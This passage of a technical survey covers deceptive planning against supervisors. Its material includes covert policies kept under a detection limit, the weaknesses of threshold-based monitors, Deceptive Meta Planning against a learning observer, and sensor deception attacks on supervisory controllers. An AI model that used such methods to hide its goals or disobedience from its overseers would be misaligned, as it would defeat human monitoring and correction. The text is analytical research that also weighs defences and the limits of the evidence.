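The analysis assumes that every nominal probability $P^o$ is positive. If the nominal model gave an event zero probability, every model in the set would have to do the same, because otherwise the divergence would be infinite. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) also requires special assumptions for sets defined by KL divergence, and relates them to the difficulty of learning robust policies for such sets.

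The methods in both papers are designed to achieve high reward and would not solve the courier's problem. If the bridge is closed 1% of the time in her nominal model, a model in which it never closes is only 0.01 nats away. Even a small set of models around the nominal one then includes it, which makes her worst-case divergence infinite. Robust planning would show that her plan has no guarantee without providing one.

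Model error can be less destructive when the agent limits its probability of detection instead of the divergence. With the wrong level of noise, one of Ma and colleagues' covert policies exceeded its detection limit but still escaped detection most of the time.

### Observers who know the policy or learn it

The Bretagnolle–Huber bound covers every test, so it holds even for a supervisor who knows the agent's plan. A supervisor who doesn't know the plan may make errors much more often than the bound requires. Santi and colleagues analyse a controller who compares the observed frequencies of transitions with the expected ones and accuses the actuator when their divergence reaches a threshold $\eta$. If the actuator's policy has a long-run divergence below $\eta$, more data only make the controller more likely to acquit it. For repeated paths in the four-state example, a fixed threshold of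 0.05 nats would have this effect. The supervisor could avoid it by lowering the threshold slowly as the paths accumulate.

Other methods, such as privately enforcing insertion functions, protect the agent only while the observer is ignorant. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* tests how quickly such protection wears off. An agent travels to one of five candidate goals on grids of 49 by 49 and 100 by 100 squares. The observer, a neural network trained on honest trips, guesses the goal from the first 40% to 60% of the path. After each trip, the observer updates on the whole path and the true goal, and the agent receives the probabilities that the observer gave to the goals. The experiment has 100 runs of 400 trips each.

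A method that keeps to largely the same ambiguous route does well at first, because the observer has seen only honest trips. It loses this advantage as the observer learns to associate the start of the route with the goal. An agent that adjusts its policy after every trip also falls behind, because it always prepares for the previous version of the observer.

The proposed method, Deceptive Meta Planning, makes the same adjustments, but after every second trip it also changes the policy that the next adjustments start from. This change is meant to produce a starting policy that will still deceive the observer after both sides have updated. Throughout the 400 trips, the observer assigned the true goal a lower probability than under any other method, and the agent's paths were only slightly longer.

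In a second test, pursuers headed for the goal that the observer considered most likely. The pursuers caught the agent more often as the observer gained experience, under every method, but the increase was slowest with Deceptive Meta Planning.

The experiment doesn't fully explain this advantage. The paper's theoretical argument relies on a second-order term for how the agent's path changes the observer's learning, but the implementation uses a first-order approximation to save computation. The observer's learning is also limited, since it makes one update from the latest trip instead of retraining on all past trips. The agent can also see the observer's predictions, which few real adversaries would reveal.

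An agent could instead choose the first part of its route in the same random way for every goal. The observer could still learn how often the agent visits each goal, but the start of a trip would give no further clue to its destination. This protection would not weaken as the observer watched more trips, although the agent might have to make long detours.

### Observers who interfere

Most of the observers so far only watch the system. *Sensor Deception Attacks Against Initial-State Privacy in Supervisory Control Systems* (Yao, Yin and Li, 2022) studies an attacker who alters the readings received by a supervisor, which controls the system by disabling events. The altered readings lead the supervisor to make wrong decisions, which cause the system to reveal that it started in a secret state. The paper's method plans the attack by tracking two state estimates, one for the supervisor and one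 for the attacker.

A similar attack could reveal the self-driving taxi's current location. Its event-disabling supervisor permits the leg from the market to the old town only if the taxi has already reported the harbour. An attacker could insert a false harbour report into the readings before a clinic trip. The supervisor would then permit the whole trip, and the genuine record, M, O, P, would reveal the clinic. The opacity proof is still correct, but it assumes that no one tampers with the readings.

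Yao and colleagues construct attacks but no defences, and illustrate their method with an academic example. A designer could use the same method to search for attacks before relying on a supervisor that disables events. The identity concealment games described earlier already include the choices of an opponent that acts openly instead of forging readings.

### Information outside the record

The courier's figure of 0.144 nats also depends on the company seeing only which road she takes. Suppose the company obtains a log of when the bridge was closed. She heads for the hill on a third of her mornings, and the bridge is open on three quarters of those, so on a quarter of all mornings the log and her choice of road together prove that she disobeyed. After ten mornings, there is a 94% probability that the company has proof.

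Arrival times could be just as revealing. An obedient courier reaches the hill road only after a guard at the bridge has sent her back. If this detour takes ten minutes, a courier who goes straight to the hill arrives ten minutes early. She could wait before delivering the parcel, but real detours vary in length, so her waiting times would need to follow the same distribution as the detour times.

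Adding a clock to the state fixes the timing problem, because the path then includes the arrival time and the convex program takes it into account. No similar fix exists for the closure log, because no choice of route can explain a trip over the hill when the bridge was open.

A designer can't list every outside source of information in advance. Differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever an observer already knows, but any other output computed from the same secret adds to the total $\varepsilon$.

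### Local optima

Several methods find only local optima, including the search for reference policies by Karabag and colleagues and the gradient methods for hiding secrets. A guarantee can still hold if the final policy is evaluated correctly. The agent of Shi and colleagues may miss a better policy, but it still achieves the conditional entropy calculated for the policy it uses. In the work of Karabag and colleagues, the agent's convex program gives the true minimum divergence for any reference policy, even one the supervisor found by local search.

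The guarantee fails when a designer searches only locally for the opponent's best reply. Ma and colleagues used such a search to find their covert policies, so an intruder might get a higher reward than those policies do under the same limit on detection. A designer who used them to judge a sensor layout could therefore underestimate the threat. Testing a battery controller against six appliance-recognition programs has the same weakness, because an untested program might identify the appliances more accurately.

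A bound that covers every possible reply, such as the coin-flip bound, avoids the problem.

### What researchers have tested outside simulation

Most of the evidence comes from proofs, small worked examples and simulated grids. The results on accumulation and linear control are mathematical. The study of learning observers used only simulated maps, and according to its conclusion, the experiments don't capture the full complexity of real planning problems.

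Recorded data provide a partial check on the assumed models, as one person's GPS traces did for the models behind false location reports. Tests of battery controllers used real household consumption data, but the batteries were simulated and the observer was a program. The University of Michigan's tablet app shows that an edit function can run fast enough to keep up with people walking, but it does not show that the function hides anything from a determined observer.

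*Online Learning of Deceptive Policies under Intermittent Observation* goes furthest towards a physical test, with real-time trials on a boat and a drone in which the agent had to handle real dynamics while it was still learning. But the paper assumes that the timing of the supervisor's checks doesn't depend on what the agent does, and it measures detectability with a likelihood ratio. A human supervisor who became suspicious would probably check more often, and might not use likelihood ratios.
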